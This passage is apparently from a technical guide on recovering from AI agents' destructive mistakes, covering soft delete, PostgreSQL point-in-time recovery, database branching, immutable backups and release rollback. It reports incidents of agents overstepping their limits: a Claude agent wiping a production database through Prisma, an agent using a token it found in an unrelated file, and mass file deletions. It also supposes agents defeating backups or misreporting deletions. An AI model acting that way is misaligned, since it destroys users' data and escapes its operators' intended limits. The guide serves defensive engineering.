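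A restored item may also come back without things it depends on. When someone deletes a key vault, Azure also deletes the role assignments that determine who may use it, and recovering the vault doesn't restore them. Atlassian lost customers' contact details along with their sites, so it couldn't immediately reach some of the people affected, and those customers couldn't open support tickets in the usual way. S3 may keep old versions of files for years, but if an agent schedules their encryption key for deletion with seven days' notice, nobody can read them after that week.

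Backups are the most important of these dependent items. ScyllaDB, a database company, used to delete a cluster's nightly backups together with the cluster. It now keeps them for one day by default and up to 60 days on request. One day is too short if someone deletes a cluster on a Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday. Soft-deleted data can also be lost when someone deletes whatever contains it. Google Cloud can't use soft delete to restore a bucket once its project has been deleted, so it recommends keeping critical backups in a different project. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* advises customers to export their own copies off-site, because only those survive the deletion of a volume or project.

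### Storage, privacy and scripts

Keeping deleted data costs money, though usually not much. Google Cloud gives the example of a customer who deletes 100,000 gigabytes over a year. At list price, a 7-day window adds about $460, or roughly 2% of that customer's storage bill. The percentage increase is larger for short-lived files. If each file in a bucket is normally deleted after one day, a 7-day window keeps it for eight days, at about eight times the price. Google Cloud therefore suggests putting temporary files in a separate bucket with soft delete off, which is sensible as long as no person or agent saves anything important there.

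Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, switched the feature off on its buckets, citing the charge and its own rule of keeping backup files for seven days. That rule covers data deleted from a customer's database, but it wouldn't help if someone deleted the backup files themselves. Versioning can also slow a bucket down if it holds too many delete markers or old versions, according to AWS.

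Privacy duties limit how long deleted data can stay recoverable. An organisation that promises to erase a person's data can't keep it indefinitely, but it can usually fit a recovery period inside the time it has for erasure. Google allows about two months for deletion from active systems and up to six months for backups, according to an undated white paper. InfoQ (2025) reported that Netflix built a platform that checks which data it may delete, removes it from many systems and keeps it recoverable for 30 days. Some erasure requests can't wait, so teams also need a way to delete data permanently straight away. Atlassian's script had one for that reason. Such requests are rarer than ordinary clean-up, so a team can restrict permanent deletion to a few people or a dedicated service and let agents do the rest.

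Soft delete also breaks scripts that expect a deleted item to be gone. Azure keeps the name of a deleted key vault reserved, so a nightly test that creates and deletes a vault under the same name will fail on its second run. An agent that meets this error has a reason to purge the old vault. Google's design rule describes a similar problem with tools such as Terraform, which have no built-in step for restoring a deleted item when its name is needed again. Google Cloud lets a new bucket take a deleted bucket's name, but nobody can restore the old bucket until someone removes the new one, so an agent that tried to fix a mistaken deletion by creating an empty replacement would block the restore.

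A delayed deletion can look like a failed one. In August 2026, a Railway customer, meirelon, described in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* how an unused volume stayed in the list even though each attempt to delete it reported success. Meirelon kept trying other methods, but the first attempt had worked, and Railway was keeping the volume for 48 hours before deleting it. An agent could make the same mistake and move on to a more destructive command. Meirelon suggested that the success message mention the 48-hour delay.

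## Restoring a database to an earlier moment

Point-in-time recovery (PITR) can help when an agent empties or overwrites a table in a running database, which deletion flags and soft delete don't protect against. It rebuilds the database as it stood at a chosen moment, using a full copy and a log of every later change. PostgreSQL, an open-source database that many hosting companies build on, offers PITR.

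### How PostgreSQL replays its log

PostgreSQL records every change to its data files in a write-ahead log (WAL) before making the change. The log exists mainly so that the server can replay recent entries after a power failure or other crash and reach a consistent state. Point-in-time recovery (PITR) replays a much longer stretch of the log, starting from a copy of the data files, which PostgreSQL's *Continuous Archiving and Point-in-Time Recovery (PITR)* calls a base backup.

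The server can keep running during the base backup. Files copied twenty minutes apart won't match, but replaying the log corrects the mismatch. An export made with pg_dump, a common tool for backing up PostgreSQL, can't serve as the starting point because it lacks information that the replay needs. A team whose nightly backup is a pg_dump export therefore doesn't have point-in-time recovery, even if it also keeps the log.

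The server writes the log in segments, normally of 16 megabytes, and reuses old ones. To keep their contents, an administrator supplies a command that copies each finished segment to an archive. A server with little activity may take a long time to fill a segment, so the archive_timeout setting can force it to start a new one sooner. PostgreSQL's suggested value is about a minute. The archived segments must run without a gap from the start of the base backup to the chosen moment.

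An agent could easily create such a gap. PostgreSQL reuses a segment once the archive command reports success, and keeps it if the command reports failure. If the archive runs out of space, segments pile up on the server until its disk fills and it shuts down. An agent told to free space might delete the waiting segments or swap in a command that always reports success. Either would get the server running again, but the gap might go unnoticed until someone needed a restore.

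To restore, an operator stops the server, sets aside a copy of the current files, clears the data directory, puts the base backup there and chooses a recovery target. The server then starts and replays the log up to that target. The copy matters because the newest log segments may not have reached the archive. An agent that skipped this step could destroy the latest changes while trying to recover older ones.

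The target can be a time, a position in the log, a named restore point or the number of a transaction (a group of changes that take effect together or not at all). Pigsty's *How PITR Works* notes that PostgreSQL keeps transactions committed before the target and rolls back any that were unfinished. By default the server pauses at the target so that the operator can inspect the data, according to a copy of the PostgreSQL manual on begriffs open source. The operator can then set a later target and continue, but going back to an earlier one means starting again from the base backup, because replay only runs forwards.

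Once the restored database accepts new writes, it has two histories that split at the moment it was restored to. PostgreSQL gives the new history its own timeline number and includes that number in the log file names, so the new files don't overwrite the old ones. Suppose someone drops a table at 17:15 on Tuesday, and at noon on Wednesday the team restores the database to 17:14. If the team later needs something from Wednesday morning, it can still restore the old timeline up to that point. It has to specify the old timeline because recovery follows the latest one by default.

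PostgreSQL can only restore a whole cluster this way, meaning all the databases that one server manages. To get back a single table, a team has to restore the whole cluster elsewhere and copy the table out. The log also leaves out the server's configuration files, which an agent may well have edited too.

### What managed services add

On RDS, AWS manages the log archive. It uploads the log every five minutes, according to AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS*, so the latest restorable time is usually a few minutes ago. A customer can restore to any moment between the start of the retention window and that time, unless the automated backups were deleted along with the database.

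RDS restores to a new database server and leaves the original alone. If someone picks the wrong moment, they lose time and pay for a second server, but they lose no data. The live database can keep taking orders while people compare the two. Switching to the new server takes some extra work. It has a different name and address, and it uses default settings unless the restore request specifies others, so the shop's software may not be able to connect to it at first.

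Managed services also offer fewer ways to specify where a recovery stops. An RDS restore request can specify a time or the latest restorable moment. On Azure's managed PostgreSQL, the settings for log positions and named restore points are read-only, so customers can't use them to choose the stopping point.

The log can still break on a managed service. An agent might speed up a large import into SQL Server, Microsoft's database, by switching it to a mode that logs less detail. AWS doesn't support this switch on RDS, and warns that it may not detect the resulting break in the log and that a restore might then be impossible.

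### One deletion and three ways to recover

The online shop from earlier takes about 40 orders an hour and has a full backup from 02:00. At 14:03:20, an agent clearing out abandoned orders deletes 300 real ones. The website keeps working. At 16:10 a customer asks about a missing order, and the staff stop taking new orders while they investigate.

If they have only the nightly backup and switch to it, they lose every order since 02:00, which is 14 hours and 10 minutes of trade, or about 567 orders. With point-in-time recovery (PITR), they can restore a copy of the database to 14:03:19. If they switch to that copy, they lose 2 hours, 6 minutes and 41 seconds of trade, or about 84 orders. They can instead keep the live database and copy only the 300 missing rows into it from the restored copy.

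| Method | Orders lost by 16:10 | The 300 deleted orders |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the nightly backup | About 567 | Back, except any placed after 02:00 |
| PITR to 14:03:19, then switch | About 84 | All back |
| PITR to 14:03:19, then copy the rows back | None | All back |

If the shop stays open during a three-hour restore, switching to the restored database would lose another 120 orders, while copying rows back from it would lose none. The staff could also copy rows from the nightly backup, but it wouldn't include orders placed since 02:00, and older ones might be out of date.

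Copying rows back takes more care than switching. The simplest method is to copy every order that is in the restored copy but missing from the live database, but this would also bring back any orders that staff deleted for good reason after 14:03:20. Comparing the first restore with a second one, to 14:03:21, shows what changed in the two seconds between them, which at 40 orders an hour is probably only the agent's work. The staff also need to check whether the deletion removed linked rows, such as the items in each order.

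In *Git4Data*, Gou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built this kind of comparison into MatrixOne, a database made by the company where most of them work. When they changed 1,000 rows in a copy of a 100-gigabyte table, their tool found the differences in 0.19 seconds, compared with 316 seconds for an equivalent query in standard SQL. Five minutes is usually fast enough after an accident, so the speed matters more for agents that compare versions all day.

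The tool can also merge two versions, but a merge wouldn't undo the shop's accident. A merge keeps any change made in only one of the versions since their last common version. Only the live database has changed since then, so the merge would keep the deletion.

### Finding the right moment

Even for a single deletion, the exact time matters. By default, PostgreSQL includes a transaction that committed exactly at the target time, so an operator who enters the time of the deletion may repeat the deletion. The time zone matters too, because the RDS console shows local time but AWS's *restore_db_instance_to_point_in_time* requires Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If the shop is in Paris in summer, two hours ahead of UTC, 14:03:19 local time is 12:03:19 UTC. An agent that sent 14:03:19 as UTC would get the database as it stood at 16:03:19 in Paris, with the 300 orders already gone.

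Finding the right moment to restore to is harder when an agent has made hundreds of small changes. A timestamped record of its commands is a good place to start, and more reliable than the agent's own summary. The database log can narrow the search further. PostgreSQL's manual says that only times and named restore points are very usable as targets, because no tool identifies the right transaction accurately. But in *PostgreSQL Recovery Targets*, Fercot (2023), a backup specialist at the database company EDB, recommends pg_waldump, which prints the log's entries. An operator can use it to look for the transaction that did the damage and stop the restore just before that point.

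A team that runs its own servers can avoid much of this work by creating a named restore point before each agent session. The program that launches the agent should create the restore point, so that it doesn't depend on the agent remembering.

If nobody knows which change caused the problem, a binary search can find it. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an order count that no longer matches the order's contents after 1,000 transactions. The agent starts from a known good state, replays the first 500 transactions and runs a check. If the check fails, it goes back and tries 250, and so on until it identifies transaction 372 as the cause. This takes about ten attempts. It only works if the check can detect the damage and later transactions don't hide it. Ten ordinary restores of three hours each would take 30 hours, so the method needs a faster way to make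 copies.

Sometimes restoring to any single moment would either lose good data or keep bad data. Suppose an agent updates 200 prices one at a time between 10:00 and 14:00 and gets 30 of them wrong, while customers keep ordering. Restoring to before the first wrong price loses up to four hours of orders, and restoring to after the last one keeps all 30 errors. The team then has to repair individual rows, using the restored copy as a reference. It also needs to know which changes the agent made, but PostgreSQL's log doesn't record which user made a change. Giving the agent its own database account and logging its commands separately would make its changes much easier to identify.

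### Files, queues and outside services

PITR restores one database without changing the systems connected to it. If the shop switches to its 14:03:19 copy, the payment company will have charged about 84 customers whose orders are missing from the database. Their invoices will still be in file storage, and a queue, which holds jobs for other programs, may still contain instructions to ship their goods.

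The restored database may also reuse order numbers, because the counter that assigns them was also set back. A queued instruction to ship order 9050 could then refer to a different customer's order. Before reopening, staff should move the counter past the highest number already used and check the queue. Copying rows back into the live database avoids most of these problems, which is another reason to prefer it.

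When RDS restores a SQL Server instance, the databases on it may be restored to points up to a second apart, and AWS warns that a transaction spanning several of them may be inconsistent afterward.

The same problem affects agents that experiment on copies. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that loads data into a Python program and tries different table designs. If the agent restores only the database, the program still holds details of the abandoned design in memory. If it restores only the program, changes from one experiment remain in the database and affect the next. The paper proposes capturing everything the session depends on, including files, running programs and the database. The agent would have to work with simulations of outside services unless those services let it return to an earlier state, which a payment company is unlikely to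 offer for real charges.

### The July 2026 Prisma incident

In July 2026 an agent erased a production database without anyone, including the agent, asking to delete it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reproduces the start of the developer's Reddit post about the accident and dates it to 28 July. The developer was trying Claude Code for the first time and wrote that it wiped the database within ten minutes. Weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping the database.

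The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, published on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The developer was reworking a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and fix problems with the database's structure.

The site used Prisma, a tool that manages a database's structure through a series of change files called migrations. Older versions of Prisma need a second, disposable database to plan a new migration. Prisma empties this "shadow" database, replays all the earlier migrations in it and uses the result to work out what structure the real database should have. According to Madden's *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (2026), written for Prisma, it does this on every run without asking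 for confirmation, because the contents aren't supposed to matter. Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one.

The agent ran "prisma migrate diff" and gave the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied the production database and began to rebuild it from out-of-date migrations, which reset all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and access keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them. The agent soon stopped, checked the damage and told the developer it was to blame.

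Several safeguards were poorly suited to this mistake. A rule that looked for delete commands would have missed it because the command was a "diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison. A flag against deleting the database server wouldn't have applied, because the server stayed up. Prisma had also added a check for AI agents. According to Prisma's *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, it requires explicit confirmation when an agent runs "prisma migrate reset", but this wipe came through a different command. A database account without permission to drop tables would probably have stopped it.

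Point-in-time recovery (PITR) suits this kind of accident well because the time of the command was known and the damage was obvious within minutes. Antipov reports that backups saved only part of the data and the developer reconstructed more from other sources. A complete log would have covered all 22 tables, so the developer probably didn't have one.

People make this mistake too. In a forum post archived by Answer Overflow, a user with about 800,000 records describes trying to repair the effects of a change an AI tool had pushed to the database. Prisma required a shadow database, so the user temporarily changed the connection address. Soon after, all the tables were gone.

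Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database. It plans a migration by comparing two descriptions of the database's structure without connecting to anything, and it refuses to run a migration on a database that isn't at the expected starting version. This removes the cause of the July mistake, which is better than adding another warning. Madden acknowledges that no tool can stop an agent that has the production password from connecting directly and running any command.

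### Branches for agents to work on

The agent in July needed a disposable database but had only the real one. Branching provides a disposable one. A branch is a database that starts out identical to another and then changes independently. Most systems use copy-on-write, in which the branch initially shares all its stored data with the original and the system copies a piece only when one side changes it. A branch of a 500-gigabyte database therefore takes almost no extra space at first. However, a branch isn't a backup, because it and the original share a single copy of the unchanged data.

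Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, builds its branches from the write-ahead log. It marks the point in the log where the branch begins and reconstructs data from the log when someone reads it. A branch can start from a past moment, which makes it a quick form of PITR. The shop's staff could branch at 14:03:19 and look up the missing orders without first restoring the whole database.

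PostgreSQL itself offers more limited options. An agent can make its changes inside one transaction and roll it back, but it can't keep several attempts side by side, and a long transaction stops the database from clearing out old row versions. PostgreSQL 18 can make a fast copy-on-write clone on some file systems, but only while nobody is connected to the original, which rules it out for most production databases.

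Agents appear to use branches heavily. *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that at Neon, agents created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. The paper doesn't give the number of users or specify whether the figures are per user. Agents often try several approaches and discard most of them, and each discarded attempt can count as a rollback, so the rollback figure doesn't mean that agents make 50 times more mistakes.

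BranchBench tests how well current systems handle this. Ang, Durand and colleagues wrote scripts that imitate five kinds of agent work. Each script repeatedly creates a branch, changes it, checks the result and may then delete it. They ran the scripts on four branching systems and two methods built into PostgreSQL, with a two-hour limit per workload. No system finished all five workloads. The table gives the completed steps for Neon and Dolt (a database modelled on the version-control tool Git), which ran the widest range of work at a reasonable speed.

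| Workload | Steps | Neon | Dolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 100 | 25 | All |
| Finding the cause of a failure | 10 | All | All |
| Data cleaning | 200 | 26 | All |
| Tree search over possible plans | 1,000 | 33 | 170 |
| Simulation | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown |

Neon gives each branch its own computing resources, so queries stay fast. But creating a branch took about 25 times as long as in Dolt, and switching between branches took about 1,500 times as long. Neon's service also allowed only 20 active branches at once, which is why it failed so many steps. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but they all share one server, and reads became up to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated. Part of the gap arose because Dolt ran on the team's own machine, while every request to Neon crossed a network.

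These limits matter less for preventing accidents than the table suggests. An agent fixing a website's database needs one branch, or perhaps three, which Neon could have handled easily. The heavier workloads imitate agents that explore hundreds of possibilities, and the researchers based the workload sizes on their estimates of future demand. The systems are also improving. Gou and colleagues ran the BranchBench workloads on MatrixOne with up to 1,000 agents at once. MatrixOne finished the software development workload in 122 seconds, while Dolt took 1,926.

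Moving an agent's good work into production is harder than creating the branch. The live database keeps changing while the agent works, so replacing it with the branch would lose those changes, just as switching to a restored copy does. If the agent has changed only the structure, a team can test its migration on the branch and then run it on production. Changed data needs a merge, which Dolt and MatrixOne support but Neon doesn't. MatrixOne's merge keeps changes that don't overlap. When both sides have changed the same row, the team can stop the merge, keep the live version or accept the branch's. Stopping is the safest choice for production data, because accepting the branch's version could overwrite a customer's latest change with the agent's older one.

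A branch also protects production only if the agent can't reach the original database. An agent with both databases' addresses in its settings file can still connect to the wrong one. And a branch of a production database contains real customers' e-mail addresses, so a program that sends order confirmations from the branch will send them to those customers.

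## Immutable backups held outside the agent's reach

Most of the recovery methods described so far rely on copies that an agent could delete with the right credentials. One request can remove an RDS database together with its automated backups, and an agent with access to PostgreSQL's log archive can empty it. An immutable backup is locked so that nobody can change or delete it before a set date. It works best when it is also stored where the agent's credentials don't work, because locks have exceptions and credentials sometimes grant more access than anyone intended.

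### What separation adds

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tested how much the location of a backup matters. The researchers backed up the files that hold an agent's memory, instructions and settings, either under the agent's own user account or under a separate account whose files the agent couldn't change. They then made one legitimate change, damaged the files and tried to restore them. In some tests they also destroyed every backup the agent's account could reach.

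| Where the backups were | Only the files damaged | Reachable backups destroyed too |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | Restored | Lost |
| A separate account | Restored | Restored |

The researchers repeated the restore for eight kinds of damage with backups in the separate account, and the files came back identical every time. Each restore in the main test also lost the legitimate change made after the backup, as the design guaranteed. The experiment shows that access alone can decide whether a restore is possible. It doesn't show how hard restoring a production database would be, because the files were small and the researchers knew in advance which backup was good.

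A calculation with invented figures shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an agent's permissions fail and it destroys production data in 1% of years, and restoring from backup fails 5% of the time. If the two failures are independent, the yearly chance of permanent loss is 1% × 5%, or 0.05%. Now suppose half of the permission failures also destroy the backups, because the same credentials give access to both. Those cases contribute 0.5%, and the other half, with their 5% chance of a failed restore, add 0.025%. The total is about 0.53%, or about ten times the original figure.

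| Share of permission failures that also destroy the backups | Yearly chance of loss if restores fail 5% of the time | Yearly chance of loss if restores fail 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.145% | 0.109% |
| 50% | 0.525% | 0.505% |

More reliable restores hardly help in the bottom row, where half of the permission failures also reach the backups. Cutting restore failures from 5% to 1% removes only about 4% of the risk there, compared with 80% when the backups are fully separate. A team in that position should separate its backups first.

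### How write-once storage works

Write-once storage lets a program add a file but rejects attempts to change or delete it until a retention period ends. S3's Object Lock does this, but only in buckets with versioning turned on. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains the rules, which would work as follows for a shop that copies its database to S3 every night.

1. An administrator turns on versioning and Object Lock for the bucket and sets a default retention period of 30 days.
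2. The backup program uploads a copy on 1 June. S3 adds 30 days to the time of the upload and stores the result, 1 July, with that version of the file.
3. If someone tries to delete that version permanently before 1 July, S3 returns an "access denied" error.
4. From 1 July, anyone with ordinary permission to delete versions can remove it.

The lock covers one version of a file, so a program can still upload a new version under the same name. A plain delete request also succeeds, because it only adds a delete marker above the locked version. An agent could report that it had deleted the backups when all of them still existed. Someone looking for the backups in an emergency might also think they were gone, so recovery instructions should explain how to list old versions.

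A retention period set on an individual upload overrides the bucket's default. If an agent rewrote the backup script and set a one-day period, each new backup would lose its protection after a day, even though the bucket's settings would look the same. A team can prevent this with a bucket policy that sets the shortest and longest retention periods S3 will accept.

Object Lock also offers a variable period for cases where nobody knows the end date in advance. The file stays locked while an "event hold" is on, and for a chosen time after someone releases the hold. If that time is 30 days, the team would have 30 days to notice that an agent had released the hold by mistake. A legal hold has no end date, but anyone with the right permission can remove it, and the protection then ends immediately unless the file also has a retention period.

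### Who can shorten or remove a lock

Governance mode, one of Object Lock's two modes, lets a principal with a special bypass permission delete a locked version, shorten its retention period or remove the period altogether, according to AWS. The request must also include an explicit option to bypass the lock. The S3 web console adds that option automatically, so a person with the permission can delete a locked backup without realising it was locked. Agents tend to use the command line, where they have to add the option themselves, although an agent that had read the documentation could easily do so.

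In compliance mode, nobody can delete a locked version or shorten its retention period, not even the root user, the login with full access to an AWS account. Users can extend the period, but the only way to delete the data early is to close the account.

AWS Backup backs up databases, disks and servers and keeps the backups in vaults. Its Vault Lock has the same two modes, but a compliance lock starts with a grace period of at least 72 hours in which an administrator can still remove it. AWS says that after this period even it cannot remove the lock while the vault contains backups.

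The command-line request for a compliance lock is the same as the one for a governance lock, except that it also specifies the length of the grace period. An agent that left out this option would create the weaker governance lock and see no error. An automated check could also miss the difference, because AWS reports a vault as "locked" even while someone can still remove the lock. The check needs to read the date when the lock becomes permanent.

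Azure and Google Cloud have similar features. A new retention policy on Azure starts out unlocked. It blocks overwriting and deletion, but an administrator can still shorten or remove it. Microsoft recommends using this state only for short tests and typically locking the policy within 24 hours. On Google Cloud, an administrator can set a retention policy on a bucket and then permanently lock the policy. The policy covers files already in the bucket as well as new ones, while a default retention period in S3 covers only files that arrive later. Google Cloud's *Object Retention Lock* describes a similar lock for individual files.

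| Service | Weaker setting, and who can shorten or remove it | Stronger setting, and what remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock | Governance mode: anyone with the bypass permission | Compliance mode: closing the AWS account |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock | Governance mode: anyone with sufficient permissions | Compliance mode: removing the lock during the grace period, or closing the AWS account |
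| Azure Blob Storage | Unlocked policy: anyone with permission to edit it | Locked policy: extending it, but not shortening or deleting it |
| Google Cloud Storage | Unlocked policy: anyone with permission to edit it | Locked policy: extending it, but not shortening or removing it |

Locking a Google Cloud bucket also places a lien on its project, which prevents the project from being deleted. A project owner can remove the lien, so an agent with an owner's credentials could remove it and then delete the project.

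The weaker settings can stop an agent whose credentials don't include permission to bypass them. Administrators usually have that permission, and agents sometimes run with an administrator's credentials. The stronger settings hold even then, unless the agent or someone else closes the account.

### Separate principals, accounts and providers

A team can begin to separate its backups by using one identity to write them, another to restore them, and a third to manage retention periods. The agent needs none of these identities for ordinary work. If it has to make a backup before a risky change, the team can let it add files without letting it delete versions or change locks.

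A separate account is stronger, because an administrator of one AWS account has no rights in another unless someone grants them. AWS Backup offers a version of this called a logically air-gapped vault. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, AWS stores the backups in an account that it owns, always under a compliance lock and for at least seven days. The customer can share the vault with a second account and restore from there. This is faster than first repairing a damaged main account, and a team can practise restores the same way.

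A company can also require several people to approve access to the vault. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends that the company create a second AWS organisation, a separately managed group of accounts, to use only for recovery. An administrator there appoints a team of approvers. If the main account becomes unusable, someone in a recovery account asks the team for access. Once enough approvers agree, the recovery account can view and restore the backups but can't change or delete them. AWS notes that approvers sign in through a separate system, so a problem with the main account's logins doesn't stop them.

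Disconnecting the approval team from the vault also requires the team's approval, so an agent with full rights over the main account couldn't remove this route to recovery on its own. People tend to approve frequent prompts without reading them, but a request to open the backup vault might come once a year, so approvers are much more likely to read it. However, someone may have to reach them at night, and the wait counts towards the RTO. AWS also keeps all approval teams in one region, in Virginia, so an outage there could delay a recovery elsewhere.

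A backup copy with a second provider survives account closure or nonpayment at the first. Separate accounts at one provider still share its billing system and contract terms. When a customer closes an AWS account, AWS suspends it for 90 days and then deletes the contents of its backup vaults, including locked vaults. If an Azure customer stops paying, Microsoft's normal data retention rules apply even to files under an active retention policy.

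How well backups protect against an agent's mistakes depends on which credentials can delete each copy. Three copies in three countries offer little protection if the agent holds one administrator key for all of them, and a second provider doesn't help if its password is in the same settings file as the first provider's. An agent at PocketOS found the token it used in an unrelated file, so teams shouldn't assume that an agent will use only the credentials someone meant to give it.

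### Encryption keys

A lock stops people from deleting an encrypted backup but doesn't necessarily protect the key needed to read it. Suppose a team locks a backup for 90 days, and the same day an agent schedules the backup's AWS key for deletion with seven days' notice. If nobody cancels the deletion, the backup will become unreadable after a week, and the team will still have to pay to store it for the remaining 83 days.

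Google Cloud removes this risk for keys in its own key service by blocking the destruction of any key that still encrypts unexpired files in a locked bucket. AWS's air-gapped vault uses an AWS-owned key unless the customer supplies one. AWS recommends its own key, and advises customers who supply theirs to keep it in a different account from the vault. For other locked backups on AWS, a team should at least deny the agent permission to schedule key deletions and set an alarm on any such request.

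Other settings can also block a restore. AWS lets users disable a server image, which prevents anyone from restoring the matching server backup until someone enables the image again. An agent tidying up old images could disable one without deleting anything. The fix is simple once someone finds the cause, but finding it might take a while during an outage.

### Copies that survived by luck

After AI agents deleted their data, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS both recovered it from copies held by their hosting providers. The agents couldn't reach those copies, but the customers hadn't arranged them and couldn't see, control or test them, or find out how old they were. A backup in a separate account offers the same protection, and the customer knows that it exists.

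William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had similar luck in November 2026. He asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes, and it deleted his whole current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, dates the accident to 4 November and says Baude discovered it when he came back from lunch. He recovered everything from the version history in Dropbox, a file-syncing service.

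The files survived because Dropbox keeps old versions on its own servers, which Cross describes as well outside anything Claude could touch. Synchronisation alone wouldn't have saved the files because, like a database replica, it copies deletions to every device. Cross's description fits the outcome, although nobody has published which Claude model or interface Baude used. An agent working in a browser signed in to Dropbox might have been able to delete the old versions too.

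Cross also describes an accident in September 2026 in which the agent could delete the project's history. A developer told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project, but the copy apparently contained a directory junction, a Windows folder that links to another, and it led the agent to the original. The agent reportedly deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, along with the local Git history, which Git normally keeps in a hidden folder inside the project. Nobody has independently verified the account. Regularly sending the history to a server where the agent can't delete it is an easy way to avoid this risk.

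### Official standards and ransomware

Government security agencies already recommend keeping backups separate, mainly because of ransomware, which encrypts an organisation's data so that attackers can demand payment. A victim with a usable backup has less reason to pay, so attackers have a motive to destroy backups too.

An agent that deletes the wrong database has no such motive, but if its credentials also give it access to the backups, it could delete them by accident, for example by running a clean-up command that covers both.

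The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight Maturity Model* sets three levels of restriction on backups. At the first level, ordinary user accounts can't change or delete backups. At the second, privileged accounts can't either, except those of backup administrators. At the third, even backup administrators can't until the retention period ends.

An agent running under a production administrator's account could delete backups at level one but not at level two. If it found a backup administrator's password, only level three would stop it from deleting them. S3's governance mode could meet level two if only backup administrators have the bypass permission, while level three needs something like compliance mode. All three levels also require organisations to test that they can restore their data.

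The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* set out what a backup service should achieve and leave the method more open. Backups should resist destructive actions, and delaying deletion can help meet this requirement. An attacker shouldn't be able to lock the customer out of every copy, and the customer should be able to restore an older version if later ones are corrupted. The principles also cover encryption key management and alerts for significant changes to backups, neither of which the Australian backup rules address.

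The Australian levels are easier to audit, because an auditor can test whether a given account can delete a backup. The British principles cover more of the ways an agent could make a backup useless without deleting it. A team that gives agents access to production would benefit from combining level three with the British advice on keys and alerts.

### Costs, errors and duties to erase

Locking data usually adds little to the price of storing it. AWS charges nothing extra for Vault Lock, and Microsoft charges the same to store immutable data as other data. The cost comes from keeping copies that nobody can delete. A company that locks a full nightly copy of a 500-gigabyte database for 30 days has to store about 15 terabytes.

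A mistake in the settings can last for years. Suppose an agent changes the shop's retention period from 30 days to 3,000 under a compliance lock, and someone corrects it a week later. The seven copies made that week, 3.5 terabytes in total, will stay for more than eight years. Google Cloud and AWS Backup accept periods of up to about 100 years, and Azure up to 400. AWS also warns that a locked vault will keep a backup forever if the backup's retention is set to "Always".

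Creating or extending a strong lock is therefore one of the least reversible actions an agent can take. AWS's web console makes people type "confirm" before it creates a vault lock, but the command line has no such step. An agent shouldn't have permission to set these locks, and a maximum retention period limits the damage if it gets that permission anyway.

Strict settings can also stop new backups from arriving. If an administrator gives a vault a minimum retention period of 35 days while the nightly job is set to 30, every new backup fails. On Azure, some SQL Server backups create a file and then append to it, which a retention policy blocks unless the team allows appending. Azure's immutable storage is also incompatible with the storage service's own point-in-time restore. A team that turns on a lock should check the next morning that a new backup has arrived.

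A lock preserves corrupted copies as well as clean ones, so the lock period, as with soft delete, has to cover both the detection delay and the restore. If an agent corrupts the shop's prices during the day on 3 June and nobody notices until 20 June, 17 nightly copies contain the wrong prices, and the last clean copy dates from 02:00 on 3 June. A 30-day lock protects that copy until 3 July, which leaves nearly two weeks for the repair. A 14-day lock would have ended on 17 June, and an automatic clean-up could have deleted the copy before anyone looked for it.

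Locks don't keep data secret either. AWS notes that Vault Lock doesn't stop someone from sharing a disk snapshot with another account directly through EC2. An agent could still expose a customer database it couldn't delete, so the team has to restrict sharing separately.

Locked backups can conflict with laws on personal data. In Europe, people can often require an organisation to erase their data, but nobody can remove one customer's records from a locked backup. Most organisations can reduce the conflict by keeping locks fairly short, perhaps 30 to 90 days, and letting old copies expire. They also need a list, stored outside the database, of the people whose data they have erased, so that they can delete those records again after a restore.

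If an organisation has to keep backups for years, it can encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy that key when the customer asks for erasure. Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources* calls this crypto-shredding and warns that it can't be reversed. An agent could also make data permanently unreadable by destroying a key by mistake, so only a dedicated erasure service should have permission to destroy the keys. Google Cloud's protection for keys in locked buckets would also block their destruction until the files expired. To avoid this, the organisation would have to encrypt the data itself before uploading it, and then protect those keys without Google's help.

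## Automated rollback of software releases

An agent can take a service down without deleting anything, by releasing a faulty version of the service's software. Backups matter less here, because the data may be intact and the old version usually still exists. A team can often restore the old version within minutes, so the harm depends mostly on how many people use the faulty one before someone notices.

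Progressive delivery limits that number by releasing a change gradually and measuring its effects. It works as a loop:

1. Send a small share of users or requests to the new version.
2. Wait, and measure errors, response times or sales.
3. Compare the results with a baseline, which can be the old version's figures for the same minutes or a fixed limit.
4. Widen the share if the new version looks healthy, hold it if the result is unclear, and roll back if the new version looks worse.

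The loop repeats until the new version serves all users or a rollback ends the release. Nobody has to watch it, which helps when agents release changes at night or many times a day.

### Canary releases, blue-green deployment and feature flags

A canary release runs the old and new versions side by side and sends perhaps 5% of requests to the new one, the canary. To roll back, the release system sends those requests to the old version again.

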